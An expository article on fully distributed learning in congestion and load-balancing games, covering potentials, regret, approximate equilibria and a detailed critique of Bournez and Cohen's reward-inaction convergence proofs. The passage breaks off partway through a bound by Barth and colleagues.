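# Fully distributed learning in games: what agents can learn from their own cost and strategy alone

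## What each agent knows and what the agents try to reach

Learning in games is the study of agents that play the same game many times and adjust their behaviour to the results. Much of the theory concerns agents that share resources, such as jobs on machines, drivers on roads, or radio transmitters on channels. A resource costs more when more agents use it, so an agent's cost depends on choices it may never see. Learning is *fully distributed* when each agent knows only its most recent cost, the action it just took, and the probabilities with which it currently chooses among its actions.

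Such a rule needs no messages, central controller or map of the network, which makes it attractive for large systems. But if a driver's usual road was slow this morning, the driver cannot tell from the travel time alone whether the road is a poor choice or another driver was trying it out. Etesami (2026) points out in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* that each agent's environment keeps changing because all the others are learning at the same time.

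### Games with shared resources

There are $n$ agents, each with a finite set of actions. In every round, all agents act at once and each incurs a cost. The actions of all agents are $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, the actions of everyone except agent $i$ are $a_{-i}$, and agent $i$'s cost is $c_i(a)$. An agent may also randomise, using a *mixed strategy* $x_i$ that gives a probability to each of its actions. Agent $i$'s expected cost is $c_i(x)$ when all agents draw their actions independently from their strategies $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$.

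Bournez and Cohen (2018), in *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms*, set out three families of such games. In a *load balancing game* an action is a single machine. Agent $i$ brings a job of weight $w_i$, the load $\lambda_r(a)$ of machine $r$ is the total weight of the jobs on it, and the agent pays

$$c_i(a)=C_{a_i}(\lambda_{a_i}(a)),$$

where the cost function $C_r$ of each machine never falls as its load rises. In a *task allocation game* the cost depends on which jobs share the machine, and different jobs on one machine can pay different amounts:

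$$c_i(a)=C_{a_i,i}(\{j: a_j=a_i\}).$$

A machine that runs its shortest job first is an example, since a short job finishes early however many long ones queue behind it.

In a *congestion game* an action is a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. The agent pays for each of them:

$$c_i(a)=\sum_{r\in a_i} C_r(\lambda_r(a)),$$

where $\lambda_r(a)$ is now the number of agents whose set contains $r$. Load balancing with equal weights is the special case in which every set has one member.

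### Rosenthal's potential

Congestion games have a property that makes them much easier to learn in than games at large. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal showed that one function tracks the incentives of all agents together. For each resource, add up the costs it would charge as its users arrived one by one, and then add over resources:

$$\Phi(a)=\sum_r\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda_r(a)} C_r(k).$$

When agent $i$ alone switches to another set, resources that belong to both sets keep the same number of users, so their terms don't change. The sum for a resource that the agent leaves loses its last term, $C_r(\lambda_r)$, which was the agent's cost for using that resource. The sum for a resource that the agent joins gains the term $C_r(\lambda_r+1)$, which is the agent's cost for using the new resource. The change in $\Phi$ therefore equals the change in the agent's own cost. A function with this property is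 a *potential function*.

A pure Nash equilibrium therefore exists. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so $\Phi$ has a minimum. At that combination no agent can lower its own cost by switching alone, because the switch would lower $\Phi$ as well. It also follows that if agents take turns, and each moves only when the move lowers its own cost, they must eventually reach a pure equilibrium and stop.

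Load balancing games with unequal job weights have a weaker form of this property. Bournez and Cohen classify all load balancing games as exact potential games, but in general this is right only for equal weights. When a machine's cost equals its load, a switch by agent $i$ changes the function $\tfrac12\sum_r\lambda_r^2$ by $w_i$ times the change in that agent's cost. The two changes have the same sign but not the same size, so the function is only an *ordinal* potential, which still guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists.

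In *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024) object to having agents take turns because somebody has to arrange the turns, an agent making a move has to know the loads on resources it is not using, and the procedure guarantees nothing to the individual agent who follows it. The procedure can also be slow. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for PLS, a class of local search problems with no known polynomial-time method.

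### Two agents and two machines

The smallest interesting case has two agents and two identical machines, A and B, with cost equal to load. An agent alone on a machine has cost 1, and agents that share a machine have cost 2 each. Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 picks A and $q$ the probability that agent 2 does. Agent 1's expected cost is $1+q$ on A and $1+(1-q)=2-q$ on B. Its expected cost is lower on A when $q<\tfrac12$ and lower on B when $q>\tfrac12$, and it is indifferent when $q=\tfrac12$. The same holds for agent 2 with $p$ in place of $q$.

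This gives three equilibria. Two are pure, $(p,q)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the agents use different machines and each has cost 1. The third is mixed, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where the agents choose the same machine half the time and each has expected cost 1.5.

Rosenthal's potential is $1+1=2$ when the agents are apart and $1+2=3$ when they are together. Its expected value is 2 plus the probability of a collision, $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, or

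$$F(p,q)=3-p-q+2pq.$$

The value of $F$ is $2$ at the pure equilibria and $2.5$ at the mixed one. Substituting $p=\tfrac12+u$ and $q=\tfrac12+v$ gives $F=2.5+2uv$. So $F$ stays the same if only one agent moves away from $\tfrac12$, falls if the two move in opposite directions, and rises if they move in the same direction. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of $F$, and rules that decrease $F$ tend to move the agents away from it.

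Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove a much more general result. They study follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules in which an agent plays the mixed strategy that minimises past cost plus a smoothing penalty. Under these rules, an equilibrium can be both stable and attracting only if it is *strict*, meaning every agent has a single best action. The two pure equilibria above are strict, and the mixed one is not.

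### Levels of information

With *full information*, an agent learns after each round what each of its actions would have cost. In a congestion game, this includes the congestion the agent itself would have added. If agent 1 is alone on machine A and agent 2 is alone on machine B, the current cost of B is 1, but agent 1 learns that B would have cost it 2, with both agents on it.

An agent with an *uncoupled* rule can work out the same figures for itself, because it knows its own cost function and sees what the others do. It does not know their cost functions. Definitions differ in how much of the others' behaviour an agent sees. In *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013), agents see the actions actually taken, while in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017), they see one another's mixed strategies.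 Even seeing mixed strategies is not enough for every game. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates a theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell that, for some families of games, no uncoupled dynamics in continuous time always lead to the Nash equilibrium.

Under *semi-bandit feedback*, an agent sees only the cost of each resource it used, not what the other agents do. Under *bandit feedback*, it sees only its total cost. For example, a driver whose route has three roads with delays of 4, 7 and 2 minutes learns all three delays under semi-bandit feedback, but only the total of 13 minutes under bandit feedback. When each action is the choice of a single machine, the two types of feedback are identical.

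A *completely uncoupled* rule uses only the agent's own past actions and total costs. Talebi notes that the agent need not know how many other agents there are, or even its own cost function, so the game is a black box to it. The agent's memory is unlimited, so it may keep an average cost for each machine, count rounds, remember its lowest cost so far, or set aside a thousand rounds for an experiment.

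A fully distributed rule takes this notebook away. Bournez and Cohen write the update as

$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+b\,F_i(r_i(t),a_i(t),x_i(t)),$$

where $r_i(t)$ is the cost just paid and $b$ is a small step size. The mixed strategy now does two jobs: it governs the next action, and it is the only record of the past. Two histories that end in the same mixed strategy lead to the same behaviour from then on.

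The rule "use A for ten rounds, then B for ten rounds, and repeat" shows that this is a real restriction. It is completely uncoupled, since an agent can follow it by counting its own actions, but it is not fully distributed. While the agent is using A, its mixed strategy is "A with probability 1", and as long as its cost stays the same, everything it may consult is identical in the third round and in the tenth, so it cannot tell when to switch. The distinction is less firm for agents that keep randomising, because probabilities are real numbers and an agent with unlimited precision could encode a long history in their later decimal places. Such a rule would not be simple, but any proof that fully distributed learning cannot do something has to exclude it.

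### What a rule may assume without mentioning it

A rule can satisfy one of these definitions and still depend on arrangements that no agent could make alone, such as a shared clock. *SIC-MMAB* (Boursier and Perchet, 2018) studies agents that pick radio channels and receive nothing when they collide. If all agents start at the same moment and can see their collisions, they can use collisions to send messages. In a time slot set aside for agent $j$ to address agent $l$, agent $j$ moves onto $l$'s channel to send a 1 and stays on its own to send a 0. The agents first use collisions to assign themselves ranks, then take turns reporting their measurements.

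In this way the agents match the performance of a central controller up to a constant factor, which contradicted lower bounds then in the literature. According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), this requires the agents to have agreed in advance who sends to whom at each time. Boursier and Perchet themselves call the assumption that all agents start at the same time unrealistic.

Someone may also have to choose which agent updates. In Bournez and Cohen's scheme, every agent acts in every round, but only one agent, chosen at random, changes its strategy, and their convergence proof depends on this. In the two-machine example, if both agents start on A and both update each round by switching to the machine that would have had a lower cost, they move together to B and then back to A, and each has a cost of 2 in every round.

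A shared schedule can also be implicit. Many methods have all agents hold their strategies fixed while they collect samples and then update together, so the agents must agree on when each phase starts and ends. Etesami compares thirteen results on learning equilibria, most of them for games whose state changes over time. Only two of the thirteen have agents update during a single continuing run of play, using one observed cost per step.

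Numbers can carry information too. In the rule of Dadi and colleagues, agents learn routes from total travel cost alone, yet the step size in round $t$ is

$$\gamma_t=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\max}\,\mu_t}{n^3m^6t}},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the weight on exploration and itself depends on the same quantities. To compute it an agent needs the number of agents $n$, the number of resources $m$, the largest possible cost $c_{\max}$ of a resource, and the count of rounds so far. The convergence theorem also has every agent use the same values. Even the replicator-like rule of Bournez and Cohen, which asks for very little, needs an upper bound on costs so that the agent can turn a cost into a number between 0 and 1.

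Boursier and Perchet assume that agents know the horizon, the total number of rounds. This assumption is mostly a convenience, because standard techniques can remove it. Other prior knowledge is harder to avoid. Each earlier decentralised rule in their comparison requires knowing either the number of agents or the gap in quality between certain channels.

Shared random numbers are the easiest assumption to overlook, since a common seed in the agents' software is enough to supply them. Suppose both agents in the two-machine game see the same coin flip. On heads, agent 1 takes A and agent 2 takes B, and on tails they swap. They never collide, and each uses both machines equally often. If each flipped its own coin, they would collide half the time. Roughgarden's everyday example of such a shared signal is a traffic light.

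### Equilibrium, regret and total cost

Learning rules rarely reach an equilibrium exactly, so most theorems concern approximate ones. Dadi and colleagues use an absolute margin, where no agent can lower its expected cost by more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own strategy. Bournez and Cohen use a relative margin, where no agent can lower its expected cost by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of its current value. In the two-machine game with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.2$, each agent has an expected cost of 1.26. Agent 1 could lower its cost to 1.2 by always choosing A, a reduction of 0.06, and agent 2 could lower its cost to 1.1 by always choosing B, a reduction of 0.16. The larger reduction is the *exploitability* of the strategy pair, so the pair is an equilibrium up to 0.16 in absolute terms and up to about 0.13 in relative terms.

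The absolute and relative margins can differ greatly. If both agents choose A, each has a cost of 2 and could reduce it to 1 by switching alone, which is far from equilibrium by either measure. Adding 98 to every cost leaves the absolute saving at 1 but reduces the relative saving from one half to one hundredth.

*Regret* compares an agent with its own past alternatives. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R_i(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T c_i(a^t)-\min_{s}\sum_{t=1}^T c_i(s,a_{-i}^t),$$

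the agent's total cost minus the total cost of its best single action in hindsight. A rule has *no regret* if $R_i(T)/T$ goes to zero or below whatever the other agents do. This is a promise to the individual, and it holds even if nobody else uses the rule. Convergence to equilibrium, by contrast, usually requires that everyone use it. Two other uses of the word need watching. In work on shared channels "regret" often means the whole group's shortfall from the best assignment, and Etesami's "Nash regret" is the time average of exploitability.

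When all agents have low regret, their joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution $\rho$ over combinations of actions such that, for every agent $i$ and every fixed action $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\rho}[c_i(a)]\le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\rho}[c_i(s,a_{-i})].$$

If $\rho$ is the record of play over $T$ rounds, the left side minus the right side at the best $s$ is exactly $R_i(T)/T$, so regret and this kind of equilibrium are linked by definition.

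The word "coarse" refers to a weakness in the definition, which lets an agent compare $\rho$ only with a fixed action chosen beforehand, not with a reply to the action that $\rho$ has just assigned to it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that has heavy penalties for ties. The players play (scissors, paper) half the time and (paper, scissors) the other half. Each earns zero on average, and no fixed gesture does better. Yet a player assigned paper knows that the opponent has scissors and would gain by switching to rock. A *correlated equilibrium* also rules out gains from switching after an action is assigned.

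Researchers accept the weaker target, coarse correlated equilibrium, because agents can reach it quickly in any game. Roughgarden shows that when each agent has at most $m$ actions, a standard no-regret rule called smooth fictitious play brings average play within $\epsilon$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium in on the order of $(\log m)/\epsilon^2$ rounds. No rule can reach a Nash equilibrium at a comparable speed in general games.

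Low total cost is a separate aim. In the two-machine game, the agents' total cost is 2 at either pure equilibrium, 3 at the mixed one, and 4 when they collide. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio between the total cost of the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible total cost. It is at most 5/2 for congestion games in which each resource's cost has the form $\alpha k+\beta$ for $k$ users, with nonnegative $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) notes that this bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria, so agents with low regret keep their total cost within a constant factor of the lowest possible, whether or not they reach a Nash equilibrium. The paper also proves that the bound disappears once $\beta$ may be negative, even if every cost that can arise remains positive.

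### Why low regret is not Nash equilibrium

Suppose the two agents repeat the following four rounds for ever.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Each pays | Agent 1 on A | Agent 1 on B | Agent 2 on A | Agent 2 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | A | B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | B | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

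The last four columns give the cost each agent would have had on a given machine, with the other agent's action unchanged. Each agent's cost is 5 per cycle. Always using the same machine would have given agent 1 a cost of 6 and agent 2 a cost of at least 5, so neither has any regret. But the fourth round is not an equilibrium, since either agent could have lowered its cost by 1 by switching machines. The average strategies are not an equilibrium either. Agent 1 uses A three quarters of the time and agent 2 half the time, and against $p=\tfrac34$ agent 2 would lower its expected cost by a quarter per round by always using B. Regret is calculated from the combinations of actions that occurred, and here the agents' actions are correlated, while a Nash equilibrium requires independent draws.

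Agents with no-regret rules can produce such a cycle. Each agent follows the cycle until the other departs from it, then switches to a standard no-regret rule. Piliouras and colleagues construct congestion games with linear costs in which no-regret agents in every round play strictly dominated actions, meaning that some other action has a lower cost whatever the others do. The theorem shows that a regret bound alone cannot rule out such play. It does not show that ordinary learning rules behave this way, because Piliouras and colleagues chose the rules to produce this result.

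### Average, best and last iterate

Theorems also differ in the kind of convergence they establish. *Last-iterate* convergence means that exploitability in round $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the agents end up playing near equilibrium. *Best-iterate* convergence means only that the lowest exploitability seen so far goes to zero. *Random-iterate* convergence, which lies between the two, means that the average exploitability over all rounds goes to zero. A fourth kind of result concerns the exploitability of the agents' time-averaged strategies, a pair they may never have played.

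In the four-round cycle the best iterate has exploitability 0, while the latest has exploitability 1 after every fourth round. In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) found such gaps, which had long seemed a feature of contrived examples, in a leading algorithm. This algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, reweights actions exponentially by past cost and counts the latest cost twice. They studied two-player zero-sum games with two actions each, under full information, and measured distance from equilibrium by the sum of both players' possible gains. When the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the best iterate's distance shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$ in all such games. The average distance over rounds can shrink as slowly as $1/\log T$, and for the last iterate no rate holds across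 all the games.

A theorem's label doesn't always show which of these guarantees it proves. Dadi and colleagues call their guarantee for congestion games "best-iterate", but they bound the average exploitability over all rounds, which gives the stronger random-iterate property. If that average is at most $\epsilon$, a round picked at random is an $\epsilon/\delta$-approximate equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta$. With an average of 0.01, at least nine rounds in ten are 0.1-approximate equilibria, though the final round may not be one of them.

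## Load balancing with a rule that uses only the last cost and the current strategy

In one of the simplest fully distributed rules, an agent moves some probability towards the machine it has just used, and moves more if the cost was low. Bournez and Cohen submitted an analysis of such rules to a conference in 2009. The forerunner is the *reward-inaction* scheme that Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar applied to games in 1994. It is named after its simplest form, in which a success makes the agent more likely to repeat its action and a failure changes nothing. In the 1994 scheme every agent updates in every round, while in Bournez and Cohen's only one does.

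### The update

In each round, every agent $i$ draws an action $a_i$ from its mixed strategy $x_i$ and pays a cost $r_i$. A lottery then selects one agent, choosing agent $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The selected agent updates its strategy and the others leave theirs alone:

$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+b\,\gamma(r_i)\,\bigl(e_{a_i}-x_i(t)\bigr).$$

Here $e_{a_i}$ is the strategy that plays $a_i$ with certainty, $b$ is a small step size, and $\gamma$ is a decreasing function with values between 0 and 1. If costs are positive and never exceed $M$, the agent can use $\gamma(r)=(M-r)/M$. The probability of the action just played rises from $x$ to $x+b\gamma(1-x)$, and every other probability is multiplied by $1-b\gamma$, so the total remains 1. A high-cost machine loses probability only because playing the other machines raises their probabilities by more.

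In the game with two agents and two identical machines, $M=2$ gives $\gamma(1)=\tfrac12$ and $\gamma(2)=0$, so an agent learns only from rounds in which it had a machine to itself. Suppose $b=0.1$, agent 1 uses machine A with probability $p=0.6$, and agent 2 uses it with probability $q=0.3$.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Probability | Cost to each | New $p$ if agent 1 updates | New $q$ if agent 2 updates |
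|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.42 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.285 |
| B, A | 0.12 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.335 |
| A, A | 0.18 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B, B | 0.28 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the lottery selects agent 1, the average change in $p$ is $0.42\times0.02-0.12\times0.03=0.0048$. If it selects agent 2, the average change in $q$ is $-0.42\times0.015+0.12\times0.035=-0.0021$. Both average changes are towards the pure equilibrium with agent 1 on A and agent 2 on B, although a single round can move either agent away from it.

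The same calculation works in general. Let $g_{i,\ell}$ be the average of $\gamma(r_i)$ when agent $i$ uses machine $\ell$ and the others draw from their current strategies. If agent $i$ updates, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x_{i,\ell}]=b\,x_{i,\ell}\Bigl(g_{i,\ell}-\sum_k x_{i,k}\,g_{i,k}\Bigr).$$

A machine gains probability on average when its $g$ is above the agent's overall average. With $\gamma(r)=(M-r)/M$ this becomes

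$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x_{i,\ell}]=\frac{b}{M}\,x_{i,\ell}\bigl(c_i(x)-c_i(\ell,x_{-i})\bigr),$$

so the agent moves towards machines whose expected cost is below what it currently pays. Agent 1's expected cost is 1.46 overall and 1.3 on A, and $0.05\times0.6\times0.16$ is again 0.0048.

$\gamma$ should be linear when costs vary, because other decreasing functions can lead the agent to the machine with the higher expected cost. Suppose machine A always costs 5, while B costs 0 or 9 with equal probability, and let $\gamma(0)=1$, $\gamma(5)=0.6$ and $\gamma(9)=0$. B has the lower expected cost, 4.5, but its average $\gamma$ is only 0.5, so the agent drifts towards A. Bournez and Cohen allow any decreasing $\gamma$ on the ground that replacing each cost $r$ by $\gamma(r)$ gives an equivalent game, which is true when costs are certain but not when they vary. From here on, $\gamma(r)=(M-r)/M$.

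### The limit of small steps

When $b$ is small, the agents need about $1/b$ rounds to change their strategies noticeably. Over that many rounds the average steps add up, while most of the randomness cancels. So it is natural to measure time as $\tau=bt$ and let $b$ go to zero. Bournez and Cohen prove that the path of strategies then converges, in the sense of weak convergence of random processes, to the solution of

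$$\frac{dx_{i,\ell}}{d\tau}=\frac{\pi_i}{M}\,x_{i,\ell}\bigl(c_i(x)-c_i(\ell,x_{-i})\bigr).$$

This is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory, where $x_{i,\ell}$ is the share of a population that has some trait. The share grows in proportion to its size and to the trait's advantage over the average.

For the two-machine game with $\pi_1=\pi_2=\tfrac12$, the equations are

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau}=\tfrac14\,p(1-p)(1-2q),\qquad \frac{dq}{d\tau}=\tfrac14\,q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

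From $(0.6,0.3)$, $p$ rises to 1 and $q$ falls to 0. In *Stochastic Learning of Equilibria in Games*, Bournez and Cohen work out all symmetric games with two agents and two actions. In games of this type, every start with $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 leads to a pure equilibrium, except on a single curve through the mixed equilibrium. The solution gets within $\epsilon$ of the pure equilibrium in time of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Here the curve is the diagonal $p=q$. Under the equation, two agents with identical starting strategies would approach $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but in the algorithm their random draws soon make their strategies differ.

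Every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point of the replicator equation, because all the machines an agent uses then have the same expected cost. Bournez and Cohen also show that every *stable* stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. If $x$ is not an equilibrium, some agent has a machine whose expected cost is lower than the agent's current expected cost by some $\delta>0$. By continuity, the difference is at least $\delta/2$ throughout some neighbourhood of $x$. If the agent gives that machine any positive probability, the probability grows exponentially, at a rate of at least $\pi_i\delta/(2M)$, until the strategies leave the neighbourhood, so $x$ is not stable.

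This result does not guarantee convergence, because in a general game the solution may never settle. It also describes a fixed stretch of time $\tau$ as $b$ shrinks, whereas someone using the rule keeps $b$ fixed and plays more and more rounds.

### Stuck in the wrong corner

The growth argument fails if the better machine has probability exactly zero. The right-hand side of the replicator equation is then also zero, and in the algorithm the agent never draws that machine and so never learns about it. Every *corner*, where each agent plays one action with certainty, is therefore stationary. For example, if both agents start on A with $p=q=1$, they stay there even though this is not an equilibrium, because an update only moves an agent towards the action it has just taken, which it already plays with certainty.

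According to Bournez and Cohen, the main convergence theorem of the 1994 paper is incorrect because play may converge to stationary points that are not equilibria. *A Dynamic Approach for Load Balancing* (Barth, Bournez and colleagues, 2009) states a similar theorem for machines with linear costs, with all agents updating together. It excludes starts at a corner, but this is not enough. For example, suppose four agents have equal jobs and can use two identical machines, A and B. Three agents start with certainty on A, and the fourth mixes. The fourth agent moves to B and the others cannot leave A, so play ends with three jobs on A and one on B. This is not an equilibrium, because an agent on A has a load of 3 and would have a load of 2 if it moved to B.

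With a fixed step size, starting with every probability above zero may not fully solve the problem, depending on the bound $M$. If $M=3$ in the two-machine game, then $\gamma(2)=\tfrac13$, and even a collision on A makes the updating agent more likely to choose A again. Suppose both agents start with probability 0.999 on A and $b=0.1$. Each update after a collision shrinks the updating agent's probability of choosing B, initially 0.001, by one thirtieth. As a result, there is about an 89% chance that both agents draw A in every round forever. With $M=2$ this cannot happen, because collisions cause no update. With $M=3$, a more balanced start and a small $b$ make the chance of getting trapped tiny, but not zero.

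Bournez and Cohen's remedy is a random perturbation. With probability $\alpha$ the selected agent makes the usual update, and with probability $1-\alpha$ it picks one of its machines uniformly at random and moves a distance $b^2$ towards it. With $\alpha=0.9$, $b=0.1$, $M=2$ and both agents starting on A, the perturbation adds 0.0005 on average to an agent's probability of using B each time that agent is selected. The ordinary update adds about 0.045 times that probability, so it becomes the larger effect once the probability passes roughly 1%.

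They also describe a patch that perturbs agents only near stationary points that are not equilibria. But an agent cannot tell from its own strategy where those points are. Agent 1 has $p=1$ both at the equilibrium $(1,0)$ and at the bad corner $(1,1)$, so a patch that depends only on $p$ must perturb it in the same way at both. Distinguishing the two points requires information about what agent 2 is doing.

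### Why the potential falls on average

To analyse the algorithm at a fixed $b$, Bournez and Cohen return to the potential $\Phi$. Let $F(x)$ be its expected value when all agents draw independently:

$$F(x)=\sum_a \Phi(a)\prod_j x_{j,a_j}.$$

Each term contains one probability from each agent, so $F$ is linear in each agent's strategy separately. When agent $i$ alone changes its strategy by $\Delta_i$, the change in $F$ is exactly $\sum_\ell \Delta_{i,\ell}\,F(\ell,x_{-i})$, with no terms of second or higher order. With an exact potential, the difference in $F$ between two of the agent's machines equals the difference in its expected cost. Putting in the average step for the unperturbed rule gives

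$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta F]=-\frac{b}{M}\sum_i \pi_i\sum_{\ell<k}x_{i,\ell}\,x_{i,k}\bigl(c_i(\ell,x_{-i})-c_i(k,x_{-i})\bigr)^2.$$

The inner sum is the variance of the expected cost across the agent's machines. It cannot be negative, so $F$ never rises on average, for any $b$. This makes $F$ a *supermartingale*. For the replicator equation, $F$ is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls along every path until the path reaches a stationary point. At $(0.6,0.3)$, $F$ falls on average by 0.00192 if agent 1 updates and by 0.00042 if agent 2 does.

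If both agents update in the same round, an extra term appears. Since $F=3-p-q+2pq$, the joint change contains $2\,\Delta p\,\Delta q$. From the table, this product is negative in both rows where anything changes, and its average contribution is $-0.0005$, on top of the $-0.0023$ from the two separate changes. So here the cross term helps. For any decreasing $\gamma$ its average is

$$4b^2\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\bigl(\gamma(2)^2-\gamma(1)^2\bigr),$$

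which is never positive. Collisions push the agents in the same direction, towards more collisions, but those pushes are weaker than the ones that separate them.

The cross term can have the opposite sign in other games. Suppose A costs 1 alone and 2 when shared, B costs 9 alone and 10 when shared, and $M=10$. At $p=q=\tfrac12$ with $b=0.1$, the cross term raises the expected potential by about 0.0006, which is tiny compared with the fall of 0.32 from the separate changes. Bournez and Cohen therefore avoid an error term of order $b^2$ by having only one agent update at a time. Learning may still work when all agents update at once, but that case needs its own analysis. *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* (2018) credits Cohen and co-authors with a 2017 result on the actual sequence of play in potential games.

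The argument is less general than Bournez and Cohen claim. They extend it to every game with an ordinal potential, where $\Phi$ only has to change in the same direction as the agent's cost. But when the other agents randomise, the expected cost and the expected potential can change in opposite directions. Suppose that moving from A to B raises an agent's cost by 1 and the potential by 10 in one situation, and lowers the cost by 10 and the potential by 1 in another. If both situations are equally likely, the move lowers the expected cost by 4.5 and raises the expected potential by 4.5, so an agent that reduces its own expected cost increases $F$.

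This gap affects task allocation games in which machines run the shortest or the longest job first, because the potential that Bournez and Cohen use there is only ordinal. It does not affect load balancing with unequal weights if costs are linear, because Barth and colleagues construct a function whose slope is always the agent's weight times its expected cost, which is enough for the argument. They also prove that no such function exists for quadratic costs and general weights. The abstract of Bournez and Cohen's 2012 conference version no longer contains the claim about all ordinal potential games.

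### How many rounds it takes

By a standard result, if a nonnegative quantity falls by at least $\eta$ on average in every round until the process reaches some target, the expected number of rounds to reach it is at most the quantity's starting value divided by $\eta$.

Cohen's *Distributed Learning of Equilibria in a Scheduling Problem* applies this to load balancing on machines of different speeds. One of the $n$ agents is chosen uniformly in each round, and $F$ falls by $bG/n$ per round on average, where $G$ is the sum over agents of the job's weight times the variance in the formula above. The expected time until $G\le\epsilon$ is therefore at most $nF(x(0))/(b\epsilon)$. This bound follows, but a small $G$ does not imply an approximate equilibrium. When both agents are stuck on A, $G$ is zero, yet each could still reduce its cost by 1.

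Bournez and Cohen aim for approximate equilibria directly. Their Theorem 5 concerns the perturbed rule in games with a suitable potential. With $b$ of order $\epsilon$, the agents reach an $\epsilon$-equilibrium from any start, with probability 1, and the expected number of rounds is

$$O\!\left(\frac{F(x(0))}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fraction of each agent's current cost.

The rate does not follow from the proof. In the last step, Bournez and Cohen use an average decrease of order $b\epsilon$ per round. Dividing $F(x(0))$ by this gives $F(x(0))/(b\epsilon)$, which is of order $F(x(0))/\epsilon^2$ when $b$ is of order $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants, for $\epsilon=b=0.01$ this means tens of thousands of rounds, while the theorem gives hundreds.

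They also do not establish the fall of order $b\epsilon$. The formula for $\mathbb{E}[\Delta F]$ contains the square of the cost difference, so close to the mixed equilibrium of the two-machine game, a possible saving of $\epsilon$ gives an average fall of order $b\epsilon^2$. Close to a bad corner, the possible saving is large, but the formula also multiplies by the probability of choosing the better machine, which may be almost zero.

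The perturbation can make $F$ rise while the agents are far from equilibrium. One example is three separate copies of the two-machine game, with six agents in all, each selected with probability one sixth. In one copy both agents are on the same machine, and each could lower its cost by 1 by switching. In the other two copies the agents are on different machines. The ordinary update changes nothing at this corner. The perturbation lowers the expected potential of the first copy by $b^2(1-\alpha)/6$ and raises that of each other copy by the same amount, so $F$ rises by $b^2(1-\alpha)/6$ overall.

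Bournez and Cohen try to get around this by looking at blocks of $k$ rounds, during which the probability of choosing a better machine grows exponentially from a value of order $b^2$. Their proof is incomplete because they do not specify $k$ or bound the change in the other agents' part of $F$ during a block.

The claimed rate is also too fast for the two-machine game. From $(0.6,0.3)$ with small $b$, play usually heads for $(1,0)$. Near that point, agent 1 could still save about $1-p$ per round by always using A, so an $\epsilon$-equilibrium requires $1-p$ to be of order $\epsilon$. No single update, perturbed or not, can multiply $1-p$ by less than $1-b/2$, so the agents need at least about $(2/b)\ln(1/\epsilon)$ rounds. With $b$ proportional to $\epsilon$, this is of order $(1/\epsilon)\log(1/\epsilon)$, which exceeds $1/\epsilon$ by a factor that grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

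The theorem's claim that agents eventually reach an equilibrium does hold for games with a pure equilibrium, but for a trivial reason. From any state, there is a fixed positive chance that the next few thousand updates will all be perturbations that pull every agent towards its machine in that equilibrium. Since this chance recurs in every block of rounds, such a run of updates eventually happens. Agents that ignored their costs and made only the random moves would also reach the equilibrium, after an extremely long wait.

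In their follow-up paper, Bournez and Cohen take another route to a time bound, with all agents updating together. They ask how far the algorithm can stray from the solution of the differential equation. If the solution needs time $T$ to come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium, they conclude that the algorithm needs a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,T\,e^{\Lambda T},$$

where $\Lambda$ limits how fast two nearby solutions can separate. The exponential appears because an early random error may grow for the rest of the run.

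This proof also needs a correction. It bounds the sum of many random errors by order $b$ without accounting for the number of errors. Random errors of size $b$ over $T/b$ rounds typically add up to about $\sqrt{bT}$. The step size must then be of order $\epsilon^2e^{-2\Lambda T}$, up to smaller factors, and the number of rounds grows to about $Te^{2\Lambda T}/\epsilon^2$. The main conclusion still holds for the symmetric two-by-two games, because $T$ is of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ from a typical start and the number of rounds is therefore still polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. For larger games, $T$ is usually unknown.

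Barth and colleagues do bound $T$ for load balancing with linear costs, but only for *relative* equilibria, in which an agent compares its cost with the machines it already uses. Every corner is a relative equilibrium. Their bound is

$$T\le\frac{F(x(0))}{(\min_i w_i)\,\epsilon^2\,\delta^*},$$

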